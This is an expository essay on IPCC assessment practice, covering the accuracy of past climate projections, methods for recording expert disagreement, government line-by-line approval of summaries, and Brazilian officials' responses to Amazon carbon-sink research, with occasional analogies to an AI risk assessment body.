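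An older report did better in a longer comparison. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* describes a 2025 evaluation by Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues. The IPCC's second assessment, published in 1996, projected that the sea would most likely rise by almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and it rose by 9 centimetres.

The match was this close partly because errors offset each other. The 1996 projection was more than 2 centimetres too low for ice-sheet melting but only about 1 centimetre too low overall, so it must have been too high for other contributions. These errors may not keep offsetting each other, because ice sheets could dominate sea-level rise later in the century. The evaluation still counts against any claim that the IPCC's sea-level projections have always been far too low. So does Slangen (2022), a review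 that found the 2013 projections highly consistent with observations for 2007–2018.

Neither comparison can test the extremes, because rapid ice loss may begin decades from now and an accurate forecast for 2025 reveals little about how likely that is. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarises a new paper warning that models still cannot capture some ice-sheet processes and that governments may need to plan for a rise of at least a metre this century.

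#### Global temperature

The temperature record gives less support to the charge of understatement. Brysse and colleagues cite a 2008 study by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who found that the 1990 report had projected too much warming. Observations were in line with the next three reports taken together. Warming of 0.33°C between 1990 and 2006 was in the upper part of the range projected in the 2001 report. Another review found that warming over the previous 25 years, 0.19°C per decade, matched the models.

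These comparisons, which stop around 2009, show no general bias towards low temperatures. The models have also overestimated warming, for example high in the tropical atmosphere. Brysse and colleagues themselves describe the record since 1995 as a mixture of accurate projections and underestimates. Their argument is strongest for processes that models represent badly or leave out, such as ice flow and the release of carbon from thawing permafrost.

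#### The Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC has also badly overstated a risk. In its 2007 report, Working Group II said the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. The authors took the date from a report by the environmental group WWF, which had relied on press coverage of one glaciologist's views. Glaciers of that size could not melt so quickly. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but the date stayed in the report. In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the authors had not properly applied its standards of evidence.

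The IPCC's mistaken claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035 was highly dramatic, so a habit of avoiding drama clearly doesn't prevent every overstatement. The claim appeared in a chapter on all of Asia, while most of the IPCC's glacier specialists were working on the Working Group I report. It did not reach the Summary for Policymakers. A single mistake can't show that the IPCC tends to exaggerate, and checking the original source would have prevented this one however the authors reached agreement.

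### Three errors that critics confuse

Critics often call an assessment "conservative" without distinguishing between three errors. Its central estimate may be too low, its range may be too narrow, or it may leave out an extreme outcome. An assessment can get the central estimate right and still make either of the other errors.

A body can check central estimates against what happens. The 1990 temperature projection proved too high, and the glacier date was wrong by a wide margin.

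It takes many projections to check whether ranges are the right width. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, so of 30 "likely" ranges on separate subjects, about 20 or more should contain the eventual outcome. If only 12 do, the authors were too confident. If all 30 do, they still used the term correctly. Cautious authors can therefore protect themselves by choosing a weak term, which tells readers less than the authors know.

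Outcomes are a poor test of whether an assessment was right to leave out an extreme possibility. If scientists give a disaster a 5% chance and it does not happen, they may still have been right. An assessment body can list beforehand the processes its estimates omit and state how large each effect might be. In 2007, such a list would have shown that ice flow could add more to sea-level rise than some of the contributions the IPCC included in its projected range.

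### What twenty experts lose in one sentence

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that studies of catastrophic AI risks typically convey disagreement through narrative or multiple scenarios rather than numbers. An AI risk assessment body could ask for probabilities instead, but it would lose much of the benefit if it then reduced them to a single verbal term such as "likely".

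Suppose it asks 20 experts how likely an AI-run cyberattack is to cut off power to a million people for a day within the next five years. Twelve of them answer 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 8, 8 and 8%. The other eight answer 25, 30, 35, 35, 40, 40, 45 and 50%. The mean is 18% and the median is 8%.

If they have to agree on a term, they will probably settle on "unlikely", which covers 14 of the 20 estimates. The 12 people with the lowest estimates would have preferred "very unlikely", and the six with the highest "about as likely as not", but nobody objects strongly enough to delay the chapter.

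The agreed sentence is defensible, but it hides the fact that there are two camps with nobody in between. It is also little help with decisions. A government might be considering a safeguard that would certainly prevent the attack and would cost a tenth as much as the damage. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability of the attack is above 10%, which is true of the mean estimate but not the median. "Unlikely" is compatible with both.

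### Ways to record disagreement

The easiest remedy is to publish all 20 estimates, without names, beside the agreed sentence. Readers would see the two camps, but they might also treat the size of each camp as evidence, though it depends on whom the body invited. If there were 12 experts in the higher camp and eight in the lower, and each camp's average stayed the same, the mean would be 24.5% instead of 18%. Experts who rely on the same model may also share its errors, so 12 similar answers can provide much less evidence than 12 independent ones.

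Structured elicitation takes more work. Organisers define the question precisely, give every expert the same evidence, and ask each one separately for low, central and high estimates, with reasons. The experts then discuss their differences and answer again. In some versions, the organisers also ask test questions whose answers they know, and give more weight to experts who do well on them.

The IPCC's rules already allow "elicitation of expert views" as grounds for a likelihood statement, according to the IPCC text that GreenFacts reproduces. In 2007, elicitation would have let the IPCC's authors ask experts about the total rise in sea level, including processes that no model captured. But careful questioning does not make experts well informed, and Jackson and colleagues note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated estimates from them.

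A minority statement would let the eight experts explain in their own words why they disagree. De Pryck and Hulme report that IPCC procedures permit formal minority reports on the Summary for Policymakers, but participants rarely use them. Supporters think visible dissent makes an assessment more credible because it shows the process was fair. But opponents could cite any dissent as proof that nothing is settled. A body could reduce this danger by printing the number of signatories, requiring them to cite evidence, and giving the majority space to reply.

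These methods help most when experts disagree about something they have all considered. Severe outcomes need separate treatment because, if most experts think them improbable, a typical range will exclude them. People who build sea defences need to know about extreme sea-level rise even if it is unlikely. Advice that accompanied the 2010 guidance encouraged authors to describe the tails of a distribution, as the 2021 report does with its two-metre outcome. Oppenheimer and colleagues would go further and have small, perhaps competing, teams write short reports on particular dangers.

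Discussing severe outcomes separately also has a drawback, because journalists may report a remote possibility as a forecast. The report should give the outcome's probability or, if no estimate is possible, explain what would have to happen first. An AI body will often need to give this explanation because it has no long record of past projections to check its ranges against. A reasonable combination would be an agreed sentence, the spread of anonymous estimates, and a separate passage on severe outcomes, with full elicitation only for the few questions that large decisions depend on.

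### Disagreement that rivals could learn from

The two groups on the invented panel may differ over one secondary belief. The lower group might assume that power companies install security updates within days, and the higher group that they take months. A survey of the companies could settle this. But if the published text contains only the word "unlikely", nobody outside the panel will know there is a disagreement to investigate, and the panel may have stopped discussing it once every member could accept the word.

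A single agreed term can also hide learning. Suppose the survey shows that updates are quick, and all eight experts in the higher group halve their estimates. The mean falls from 18% to 10.5%, but the right term is still "unlikely", so a reader comparing the old and new reports would conclude that nobody had changed their mind.

Seeking consensus may also help rivals to learn. An author who needs a colleague's agreement has to find out what that colleague would accept as evidence, whereas two authors who can each publish their own estimate may never discuss the difference. De Pryck and Hulme distinguish consensus as a product from consensus as a process of negotiating between interpretations. The process could change minds even if the change doesn't show in the product. Without measurements of authors' beliefs before and after, it is unclear which effect is stronger.

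The sea-level dispute suggests that outsiders lose more from consensus wording than specialists do. Garner and colleagues count 20 new projections between the 2007 and 2013 reports, and attribute the increase partly to dissatisfaction with the physical models and partly to new evidence of ice loss. Scientists in the field knew what the 2007 authors had disagreed about and kept working on it. A legislator or an insurance company with only the summary had much less information. The dispute was also between scientists who favored different research methods, and political coalitions might have been less willing to let new measurements decide it.

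Agreement between people who started far apart is valuable evidence, so an assessment body should still seek agreed wording. Just before and just after the authors discuss each major finding, it could give them the private questionnaire described earlier. If they agree on wording but their estimates stay far apart, they have only negotiated a text. If their estimates converge but hardly any of them can give a reason for the change, they have probably yielded to group pressure.

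## Putting the summary to governments line by line

Once the authors have settled the wording of the Summary for Policymakers, governments have to approve it, in a session that usually lasts about a week. Because they decide by consensus, one government can hold up a sentence that all the others accept.

### One sentence from draft to footnote

In March 2023 governments met in Interlaken, Switzerland, to approve the summary of the sixth assessment's synthesis report. One sentence in the draft described how greenhouse gases had contributed to global warming and named carbon dioxide and methane in brackets. *58th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-58)* (2023), from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN environmental meetings, records the argument over the bracketed words.

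IPCC authors learn from governments' written comments on the draft where trouble is likely. *Governmental Approval* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022) describes how they then check that they can trace each statement to evidence in the chapters. They may soften a sentence in advance or decide to defend it. They have about two weeks to revise the text, and do much of the work at the venue. According to Hughes, the chairs think hard about when to release the new version. An early release lets governments prepare stronger objections, but if it comes late, they complain that they had no time to read it.

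In the session, the chair projects each sentence onto a screen and invites comments. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted to delete the brackets, while the United States wanted to keep them. Hughes notes that Saudi delegates have tried since 1990 to stop IPCC summaries from singling out carbon dioxide. New Zealand suggested writing that carbon dioxide came first, "followed by" methane. Togo and Niger liked this wording because it would help countries with few resources decide what to tackle first.

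The authors must say whether a proposal is consistent with the underlying report. They accepted New Zealand's wording, but Saudi Arabia and China still objected, pointing out that the two gases contribute differently in the short and long term. The authors' approval allowed governments to adopt the wording but did not require them to.

Hoesung Lee, then the IPCC's chair, sent the sentence to a huddle, an informal meeting at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If a dispute involves more countries, the chair can set up a contact group instead. A contact group has its own room and two government co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and can go on for days.

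By Tuesday afternoon the huddle had agreed to remove the brackets and put the exact contribution of each gas in a new footnote. The footnote contains more information than the brackets did, but fewer people will read it. India asked for it to give each gas's lifetime as well, but an author said this was impossible because scientists have not agreed on one for carbon dioxide.

If a huddle or contact group fails to agree, the IPCC can record the disagreement, for example in a footnote that names the objecting government. Delegates dislike this and usually ask for their reservations to go into the minutes instead. In 1995 Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection when it was about to be the only country named in such a footnote. Otherwise, governments can delete the disputed sentence.

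### What authors can refuse

Authors can refuse any change that contradicts the chapters. Governments could in theory proceed without them, but De Pryck and Hulme think this would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. In 2023 an author turned down an Iranian request to mention natural causes of warming, because their contribution was minimal. Authors also choose the calibrated language. When Ecuador questioned a "high confidence" label, Lee reminded delegates that this was the authors' decision.

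In practice their control is weaker. In 2007 an author reportedly walked out after objections from China and Saudi Arabia led to a lower certainty level for one statement, although accounts differ.

Authors have much less power to stop governments from deleting a finding than from distorting it. The summary must be consistent with the chapters, but it can leave out a finding and still meet that rule.

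IPCC authors have sometimes threatened to resign over governments' changes to a summary. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, which made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative". Go-betweens carried proposals between the two camps the next day, and the paragraph survived. This is one author's memory, but the threat makes sense, since a summary disowned by its scientists would be of little use to governments. Authors could not make such a threat over every lost sentence.

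Getting angry seems to work less well. Benjamin Santer lost his temper in Madrid in 1995 when the Saudis renewed their objections to his chapter's findings. The head of their delegation, Mohammad Al Sabban, replied that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion".

### How much the summaries change

Memories like these come mostly from the worst moments of a session. In *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) more systematically compared the drafts that governments reviewed with the final versions of all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments. Each summary grew by between 17% and 53%, not counting figures and tables.

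The sessions account for only part of this growth, because authors had already revised the drafts in response to written comments. Mach and colleagues could separate the two stages for one summary, that of the 2014 report on impacts and adaptation. It grew by 25%, including 13% before the session began. They counted 886 changes, 598 made before the session and 288 during it, and assigned up to two purposes to each.

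| Purpose of the change | Share before the session | Share during the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Emphasis and balance | 12% | 17% |
| More complete examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Relevance to policy | 6% | 15% |

Supporters of approval often say that it makes the text clearer, but the evidence is mixed. Only four of the eight summaries became easier to read, as measured by a standard formula based on word and sentence length. Most did link ideas more explicitly after approval. But seven of the eight final versions used more abstract language than comparable, professionally edited summaries by the World Bank and the US government.

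Politically sensitive passages usually grew. A passage in the 2013 summary about the apparent slowdown in warming went from 54 words to 128, as governments asked for explanations and qualifications. When governments could not agree, they cut heavily. For most summaries, the number of words deleted was at most 17% of the number added. The figure was 47% for the 2007 summary on impacts and 33% for the 2014 summary on mitigation, and both sessions were unusually tense. Mach and colleagues could not tell whether the tension caused the cuts. Extensive rewriting before the session may have caused some of the tension by leaving delegates with too much new text to absorb.

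One of these researchers, Chris Field, had co-chaired the working group whose summary they examined most closely, and they relied on their own knowledge of the process to classify the changes. Field called approval "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. In the same article, Gabriel Chan, who had worked on the 2014 mitigation report, said the study matched his experience but had not examined how well the summaries represented the full reports. This gap is serious because a summary can become longer and more cohesive while losing its most important finding.

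### Whose comments succeed

Governments submitted 4,954 written comments on the draft summary of the 2022 mitigation report. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) traces what happened to 3,646 of them. It excludes 598 comments that concerned several passages, 253 that made several points, 304 from the European Union and 153 that only corrected things like grammar.

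IPCC authors incorporated about 31% of these comments and deleted something in response to about 8%. The researchers counted any change, however small, that addressed a comment. Their figures cover only written comments on the draft and exclude changes governments won by speaking in the session.

#### One comment from the United States

In comment 14636, the United States asked about a figure on renewable energy. Solar panels and onshore wind turbines each had about 700 gigawatts of capacity in 2020, but the draft listed solar at 3% of the electricity market and wind at 6%. The United States asked whether the difference was due to their capacity factors (how much electricity they produce compared with running at full power all the time). If so, it wanted the caption to include this explanation.

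The authors rewrote the caption to explain that wind produces about twice as much electricity as solar from the same installed capacity. Crippa and Bayer therefore recorded the comment as incorporated, with no deletion.

The figure drew on two chapters with a total of 24 authors. Four worked in the United States, three at universities and one at a national laboratory. American academics made up 12.5% of the people responsible for the comment, and American researchers of all kinds made up 16.7%. The study classifies authors by workplace, not citizenship.

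#### The advantage of having authors at home

Crippa and Bayer calculated such a share for every comment and estimated its effect with this model:

chance of acceptance = *β* × share of authors from the commenting country + country effect + passage effect

The country effect accounts for some governments writing better comments in general, perhaps because they have more staff or work in English, and the passage effect accounts for some parts of a text being easier to change. The remaining variation shows whether a government does better than usual on passages where more of the authors work in its country.

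Each additional percentage point in the share of academic authors working in the commenting country raised the chance of acceptance by about 0.7 points (*β* = 0.007). The American comment's 12.5% share would add about nine points. The predicted acceptance rate rises from 43% when none of the academics work in the commenting country to 63% when about a third do. Both figures are above the actual average of 31%, so the 20-point difference is more informative than either level.

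The result for deletions is much weaker. The predicted chance rises from 4% to 8%, but the estimate is not statistically significant at the 5% level once the model includes country effects. Governments can also have high success rates with few or no authors from their own country, as Belgium and Saint Lucia did.

One explanation is that governments put pressure on their authors, but Crippa and Bayer think career incentives are more likely. An academic who helps a government's preferred topic into the report may later benefit when that government funds research on it or appoints expert advisers. They point out that the effect was clearest for academics and not statistically significant for authors who worked in ministries, companies or international organisations. This is weaker support than it seems, because the estimate for the second group was 0.005, the same as for researchers as a whole,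 but less precise.

Expertise could also explain much of the pattern. A country that is strong in energy research, for example, will supply more authors for the energy chapter and may also send better comments on energy, since well-resourced governments consult their national experts during the review. The country effect cannot remove an advantage specific to one subject. Crippa and Bayer controlled for the length, readability and vocabulary of comments, but not for whether they were correct, and the American comment about wind and solar deserved to succeed whoever handled it.

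Governments were no more likely to comment on passages by authors from their own country than on other passages, which largely dispels the worry that they target those passages.

#### The survey and the experiment that found nothing

To test their explanation, Crippa and Bayer invited all 1,201 authors from the fifth and sixth assessments to take a survey in late 2025, and 225 (19%) took part. About two thirds of respondents said that IPCC reports influence national research strategies and funding. Fewer, 26%, gave future academic or political appointments as a reason for becoming an author. However, 49% had faced a conflict between the report's scientific integrity and promoting their own research, or had heard other authors describe one. Only 10% considered the summaries purely scientific documents.

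The survey also included an experiment in which authors read six invented draft statements, each with an invented government comment, and decided whether to change the text. In one comment, the government asked them to replace "high confidence" with "medium-to-high confidence" in a statement about crop failures and deaths from heat. Half the comments appeared to come from the country where the author worked, and the rest from other countries chosen at random.

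Authors showed no significant difference in how often they accepted comments from their own country and from others. The 167 authors in the main analysis accepted about 54% of comments from other countries and about five percentage points fewer from their own. Authors who were not researchers were about 20 points less likely to accept a comment from their own country, but there were only 19 of them. The study team estimates that it would have needed about 400 participants to detect an effect as small as the overall one.

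They suggest two reasons why the experiment did not match the real comments. Participants had no underlying report to justify their decisions, and each decided alone, whereas real authors work in teams. Someone who worries about looking like a loyal nationalist might therefore be stricter with their own government than usual. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. The experiment is just as consistent with authors having no national bias, and with governments writing better comments on subjects where they have experts.

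Independent specialists could rate the real comments without knowing which country sent them. If comments they rated equally good still did better with authors from the same country, the case for favouritism would be much stronger.

### The carbon budget and the income groups

Two disputes from the fifth assessment show how differently the sessions can end. The first was over the carbon budget, the total carbon dioxide people can emit before warming passes a chosen limit. The budget relies on the finding that warming rises almost in proportion to all the carbon dioxide ever emitted. *Changing climate change* (Lahn, 2020) traces how a group of scientists developed the idea and brought it into the 2013 report on physical science. The budget had uncomfortable implications for many governments. Emissions would have to fall to about zero, much of the world's fossil fuel would have to stay in the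 ground, and countries would have to share what was left of the budget.

China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil were among the countries that opposed the passage. A common complaint was that its main figure concentrated on carbon dioxide and ignored other gases. The authors knew from review comments and rumours to expect opposition, and had backed every sentence in the chapter with plenty of references. During the session, they stayed in contact with colleagues elsewhere who could compile model results when delegates asked for new numbers. The argument lasted into the early hours of the final day. As the press conference approached, the objectors gave way and the session approved the passage with some additions. By Mach and colleagues' count, it grew from 145 to 275 words.

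The second dispute came in Berlin in April 2014, when governments met to approve the summary on mitigation. Figures in the draft showed emissions for countries grouped by income. The Kyoto climate treaty had required only developed countries to make specified cuts, and governments were now negotiating its successor. According to Hughes, developed countries wanted to reconsider that division based on income, while some developing countries with fast-growing emissions wanted to keep it. After a contact group met over three days without reaching agreement, governments removed the figures and the related text. Hughes counts four deleted figures, while Mach and colleagues count three, plus ten panels from other figures. IPCC authors published the deleted figures in *Science*, and the analysis stayed in the full report.

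#### What was different in 2014

Neither political stakes nor time pressure explains why governments accepted the carbon budget in 2013 but removed the figures on income groups in 2014. The carbon budget threatened oil exporters at least as much as those figures did. Time pressure made the objectors give way in 2013, but it helped to get the figures removed in 2014.

A more likely reason is that the authors in 2013 could answer objections with evidence. The link between carbon dioxide and warming is a physical relationship, so more model results could strengthen the case. In 2014 the governments disagreed about which facts to show. Hughes associates the developed countries' position with a comment that developing countries had produced 48% of emissions since 1850. China complained that the draft emphasised the years from 2000 to 2010 and left out historical emissions per person. Both sides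 could be right about the numbers, and more data would only have given them another way of grouping countries to dispute.

The carbon budget also set only a global total, which left open the hardest question of how much each country could use. Grouping countries by income, by contrast, suggested which ones should do more, a year before governments were due to conclude a new agreement. Opponents said openly that they feared policymakers would use the figures in those negotiations. This explanation is an inference from only two cases.

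#### A section on governments' own agreements

Another dispute at the Berlin session fits the same explanation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, was one of two lead authors responsible for a section on international cooperation, which assessed research on climate agreements. He described what happened to it in a letter to the working group's co-chairs, which he later published in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014).

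Governments reached the section at about ten on the last Friday night and were unwilling to discuss it in the full session. A contact group had two hours to find acceptable text. Stavins says the group removed anything that made any one government uncomfortable, which came to almost 75% of the section. Mach and colleagues compared matching paragraphs in the review draft and the final version and found a 66% reduction. At about three in the morning, the full session approved what was left.

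Several delegates in the contact group were also negotiators in the UN climate talks, so the IPCC was asking them to approve an assessment of their own work. Stavins did not blame them personally and thought almost any delegate would have acted the same way. He considered the conflict of interest impossible to resolve under the existing rules.

### How approval worked in 2023

The 2023 session finished two days late, even though its task was easier in some respects because it mostly reused text that governments had already approved in earlier reports.

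One long argument was about the cost of renewable energy. Denmark, Norway and Germany asked the authors to add that solar and wind power was "now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". Saudi Arabia strongly opposed this. The authors instead proposed saying that keeping high-emission systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than switching to low-emission ones. Finland and Denmark still wanted the plainer message, but the session approved the authors' version.

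Saudi Arabia also secured a qualification in a headline statement about fossil fuel infrastructure. The draft said that emissions from existing and planned infrastructure would exceed the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C. The approved version adds "without additional abatement", meaning without measures such as capturing the carbon dioxide. A comparison with the budget for 2°C was removed from the same headline, despite objections from China and Luxembourg, though delegates later discussed it in a paragraph further down.

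Objections did not always succeed. India wanted to delete a sentence stating that there was more carbon dioxide in the air in 2019 than at any time in at least two million years, on the grounds that it gave policymakers nothing to act on. Nineteen countries defended the sentence, and the session approved it unchanged. But France and 15 other countries failed to get a figure added that showed how emissions cause warming. Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it, and a huddle could not reach agreement. Keeping a sentence in the draft is evidently easier than adding a figure to it, since both need consensus but the authors already support what is in the draft.

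Some changes clearly improved the summary. Delegates found the label "water scarcity" confusing in a figure that could show both positive and negative effects, so the authors changed it to "physical water availability". At the request of several governments, they also added Indigenous Peoples and the least developed countries to a list of communities that climate change had hit especially hard.

### False, weakened and missing statements

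The approval process can damage a summary in at least three ways, though critics often say simply that governments "water down" the science. The safeguards work better against some of these than others.

The authors' right to refuse changes is a strong safeguard against false statements, which would contradict the evidence in the chapters. None of these disputes clearly produced such a statement. The nearest case is a table of carbon budgets in the 2014 synthesis report. Some developing countries wanted it to include a budget for 1.5°C, which researchers had hardly studied. The authors worked out figures from models designed for higher temperatures, partly because they feared that those countries would otherwise oppose the table. Lahn considers the scientific basis for these figures weak. They are not necessarily wrong, but the case shows that the need for approval can lead authors to add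 poorly supported material as well as remove good material.

A weakened statement is true but tells readers less than the evidence would allow. *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* recounts an example from 1995, as recalled by the climate scientist Michael Mann. The draft called human influence on the climate "appreciable". After two days of argument with oil-exporting countries, the summary called it "discernible", which means only that scientists could detect it. The 2023 sentence on energy costs is less clearly an example of weakening, because the stronger wording came from governments, not the authors' draft.

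The qualification "without additional abatement" makes the headline more exact, because power stations would emit less if their owners fitted equipment to capture carbon dioxide. It also draws attention to a technology that oil exporters favour. Saudi Arabia tried to insert the word "unabated" at least seven times in the 2022 mitigation summary. Repeating the word that often could make the text harder to follow.

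Deletions are the hardest changes to notice. Someone who reads the 2014 summary cannot tell that it once contained emissions by income group. Every remaining sentence may be accurate, yet the summary gives a poorer account of the evidence than the chapters do. The best-documented losses are deletions, which are also the changes authors have the least power to prevent. They add to whatever the authors left out of their draft through their own caution.

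### Whether approval is worth the cost

The main argument for approval is that it gives governments a share in the result. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". A minister who dislikes a finding can't easily dismiss it as the work of foreign scientists if the ministry's own delegate agreed to the sentence, whether or not the delegate believed it.

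Approved text carries weight in later IPCC sessions. In 2023 Saudi Arabia and India wanted the term "best estimate" defined, and Lee replied that governments had already approved it in the physical science report. Authors and delegates argued similarly on other points. Campaigners have also used the summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate policy.

Approving a summary makes it awkward for governments to disown the text, but they can still distance themselves from it. In 2018 the United States agreed to the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of warming, then had the minutes record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference that December, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

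#### Who is in the room

The argument about ownership is also weaker for governments that take little part. Hughes looked at five sessions that approved synthesis reports between 1990 and 2023. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one, 104 sent a single delegate on average. One person cannot attend the full session and a contact group at the same time, or stay alert through several nights of negotiation. Much of the work outside the full session is also done only in English.

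A large delegation alone does not bring influence. Japan has had the largest delegations, averaging 15 people, but it spoke far less than India during the sixth assessment. In that assessment's three working group sessions, the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions by the 30 or so most active participants. Small island states have found ways to participate more. Saint Kitts and Nevis, for example, sent four people in 2023, three of them from the research institute Climate Analytics.

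Long sessions make the imbalance worse. By the Saturday night in 2023, many delegates from developing countries had left because they could not change their travel plans. One who remained said, close to tears, that "the inclusive process is not happening". The remaining delegates approved the summary the next day. Agreement among those who stay to the end is weaker evidence of consensus than agreement among all 195 IPCC members would be.

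#### Where approval works best

This evidence suggests that approval is most defensible for findings that authors can support with further data, such as the carbon budget. Governments will scrutinize the wording, and they can hardly claim afterwards that they weren't consulted. Approval is least defensible for findings about the governments themselves. The sections on income groups and international cooperation might have been more useful to the public than much of what stayed in the summary, but the people who had to approve them represented the countries being assessed. An AI risk assessment body would have the same problem if it asked governments to approve a comparison of their own safety rules.

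Several critics want readers to pay more attention to documents that governments do not approve line by line. Stavins recommends the technical summary, a longer document that the authors write themselves, and the chapters' executive summaries. Other researchers would move the most contentious political questions to separate bodies outside governments' control. Both proposals protect the findings but give up some of the ownership that approval is supposed to give governments. Stavins, Chan and some of their fellow authors also make a more modest suggestion, reported by Inside Climate News, to give scientists and policymakers more time together before the approval session.

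A body that keeps line-by-line approval could publish the authors' final draft beside the approved text, with a reason for each deletion. The IPCC already publishes governments' written comments, which made Crippa and Bayer's study possible, but much of the decisive bargaining happens in contact groups and huddles, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin does not report which country argued for what there. A list of deletions would show outsiders what was removed, even if it did not name the government responsible.

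The same records would give early warning of trouble. A sharp rise in deletions compared with additions would suggest that governments had stopped negotiating over wording and started removing whole subjects. If most of the deletions came in the last few hours, the session was probably too short or the chairs had left the hardest questions too late. The body should also count the delegations present when each section passes, because a list of registered delegations would not show which were absent.

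## What government delegates took from taking part

Supporters of line-by-line approval say it gives governments "ownership" of the findings. Chris Field and Vicente Barros, two former members of the IPCC's Bureau, wrote that approval sessions "generate broadly shared ownership of scientific knowledge on climate change", as De Pryck and Hulme report. A government can share ownership of a text that its delegate doubts, so shared ownership does not show that delegates were convinced.

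### Four things ownership could mean

In 2023 governments approved the finding that existing and planned fossil fuel infrastructure would, without additional abatement, emit more CO2 than the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C allows. A delegate who sat through that debate could probably explain the finding to a minister, and might also believe it. The delegate's government might then find it hard to dispute the finding at the next climate conference, and might eventually cancel a coal plant.

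These outcomes can occur separately, so each needs its own evidence. A delegate who spends three days weakening a sentence has to understand it well but may still disagree with it. A ministry may cancel a coal plant because gas has become cheaper, even if its delegates learned nothing from the IPCC.

| Outcome | What would show it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the text | A quiz for delegates before and after the session | No published quiz of delegates; British MPs, who did not attend, did badly on one |
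| Believing it | Private estimates before and after | The Paris experiment, on policymakers who were not necessarily IPCC delegates |
| Being bound by it in later talks | Governments avoid disputing what they approved | Mixed, as the 2018 report on 1.5°C shows |
| Changing policy | A decision the government would not otherwise have made | Indirect, mainly from interviews in Brazil |

Delegates' own accounts mostly concern the negotiations. Arthur Petersen, who represented the Netherlands at IPCC sessions and has studied them as a scholar, sorts the arguments he heard into six kinds, which De Pryck and Hulme list as clarity, scientific accuracy, balance, relevance to policy, avoiding instructions to policymakers, and consistency with procedure. All six are reasons for changing a sentence, and a delegate can use any of them without revealing a personal opinion of the science. The Kenyan delegate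 who changed position in Madrid in 1995 is still the clearest case of persuasion, but that story comes from one of the scientists who persuaded him.

### Brazilian officials and the Amazon

The fullest evidence about how officials treat climate science comes from Brazil. *A Science-Policy Interface in the Global South* (Lahsen 2009) draws on fieldwork among Brazilian scientists, officials and activists that began in 1999. Lahsen conducted most of the interviews in 2002 and followed events until 2006. She studied a large research programme in the Amazon and its effect on national policy, so her findings are only indirectly relevant to the IPCC.

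#### A dispute over one forest

The programme brought together Brazilian, American and European scientists and cost about $12–15 million a year. One of its aims was to find out whether undisturbed rainforest is a carbon sink, meaning it absorbs more carbon than it releases.

Researchers put instruments on towers above the treetops to measure the carbon dioxide that air carried into and out of the forest. European and Brazilian teams reported that the forest absorbed a net 1.5 to 6 tons of carbon per hectare each year. The top of that range contradicted the textbook view in ecology that a mature forest releases about as much carbon as it absorbs.

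American scientists suspected that the towers missed carbon at night. The forest absorbs carbon dioxide by day and releases it after dark, but the night air over the Amazon is often so still that the gas can drift away along the ground without reaching the instruments. Suppose a forest absorbs 20 tons by day and releases 19 at night. It absorbs a net one ton, but if the towers miss four tons of the release, it appears to absorb five. The Americans applied a mathematical correction for still nights. The Europeans replied that in the Amazon the correction introduced as much error as it removed.

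Money and treaty obligations depended on how much carbon the Amazon absorbed. Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries could count some of the carbon their land absorbed towards their targets. Scientists thought they knew roughly how much carbon the world's land absorbed in total, so a bigger sink in the Amazon left less for North America to claim. Researchers on each side suspected the other of serving its government's interests, though Lahsen found no evidence that NASA, the main American funder, pressed anyone for particular results.

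#### Why officials doubted their own scientists

Brazilian scientists mostly favoured the large-sink estimate, and many hoped it would help save the forest. Carlos Nobre, who co-founded the programme, estimated that Brazil's forests provided services worth $1.5–6 billion a year. Lahsen found 12 Brazilian press articles on the question from 2002, and eight of them presented evidence for a sink. The large sink also prevailed in a 2000 IPCC report, which left out warnings that the six-ton figure was unreliable.

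An IPCC report, respected national scientists and a possible source of income therefore all gave Brazil's officials reason to accept the claim. Officials in the ministries of foreign relations and of science and technology, which controlled climate policy, still rejected it, and one called the evidence "junk science".

Lahsen traces their reaction largely to policy. Deforestation caused about three quarters of Brazil's greenhouse gas emissions, and its diplomats wanted to keep the subject out of climate talks. If the forest was a large carbon sink, cutting it down looked even worse. The government also opposed a proposal to let rich countries earn credits by paying to preserve standing forest. It argued that loggers might move elsewhere and that polluters could pay to avoid cutting their own emissions.

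Some officials also distrusted the scientists themselves, who they thought wanted grants, had ties to campaign groups and did not understand diplomacy. Many had trained abroad, which one official saw as another source of bias. Without a domestic way of thinking, he said, "you are like a parrot, you are repeating what people are teaching you".

The environment ministry, which wanted more money for forest protection, welcomed the evidence for a sink. So two parts of one government had access to the same studies and read them in line with policies they already favoured. The advocacy coalition framework would predict this, though Lahsen had no record of what either group believed before the studies appeared.

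#### When the sceptics have a point

The official who spoke of junk science also gave technical reasons. He said there were too few towers to represent the whole Amazon, and he raised the problem of still nights, which also worried the American scientists. He was partly right, since by 2006 the European teams accepted that six tons was far too high, and most estimates lay between zero and one ton.

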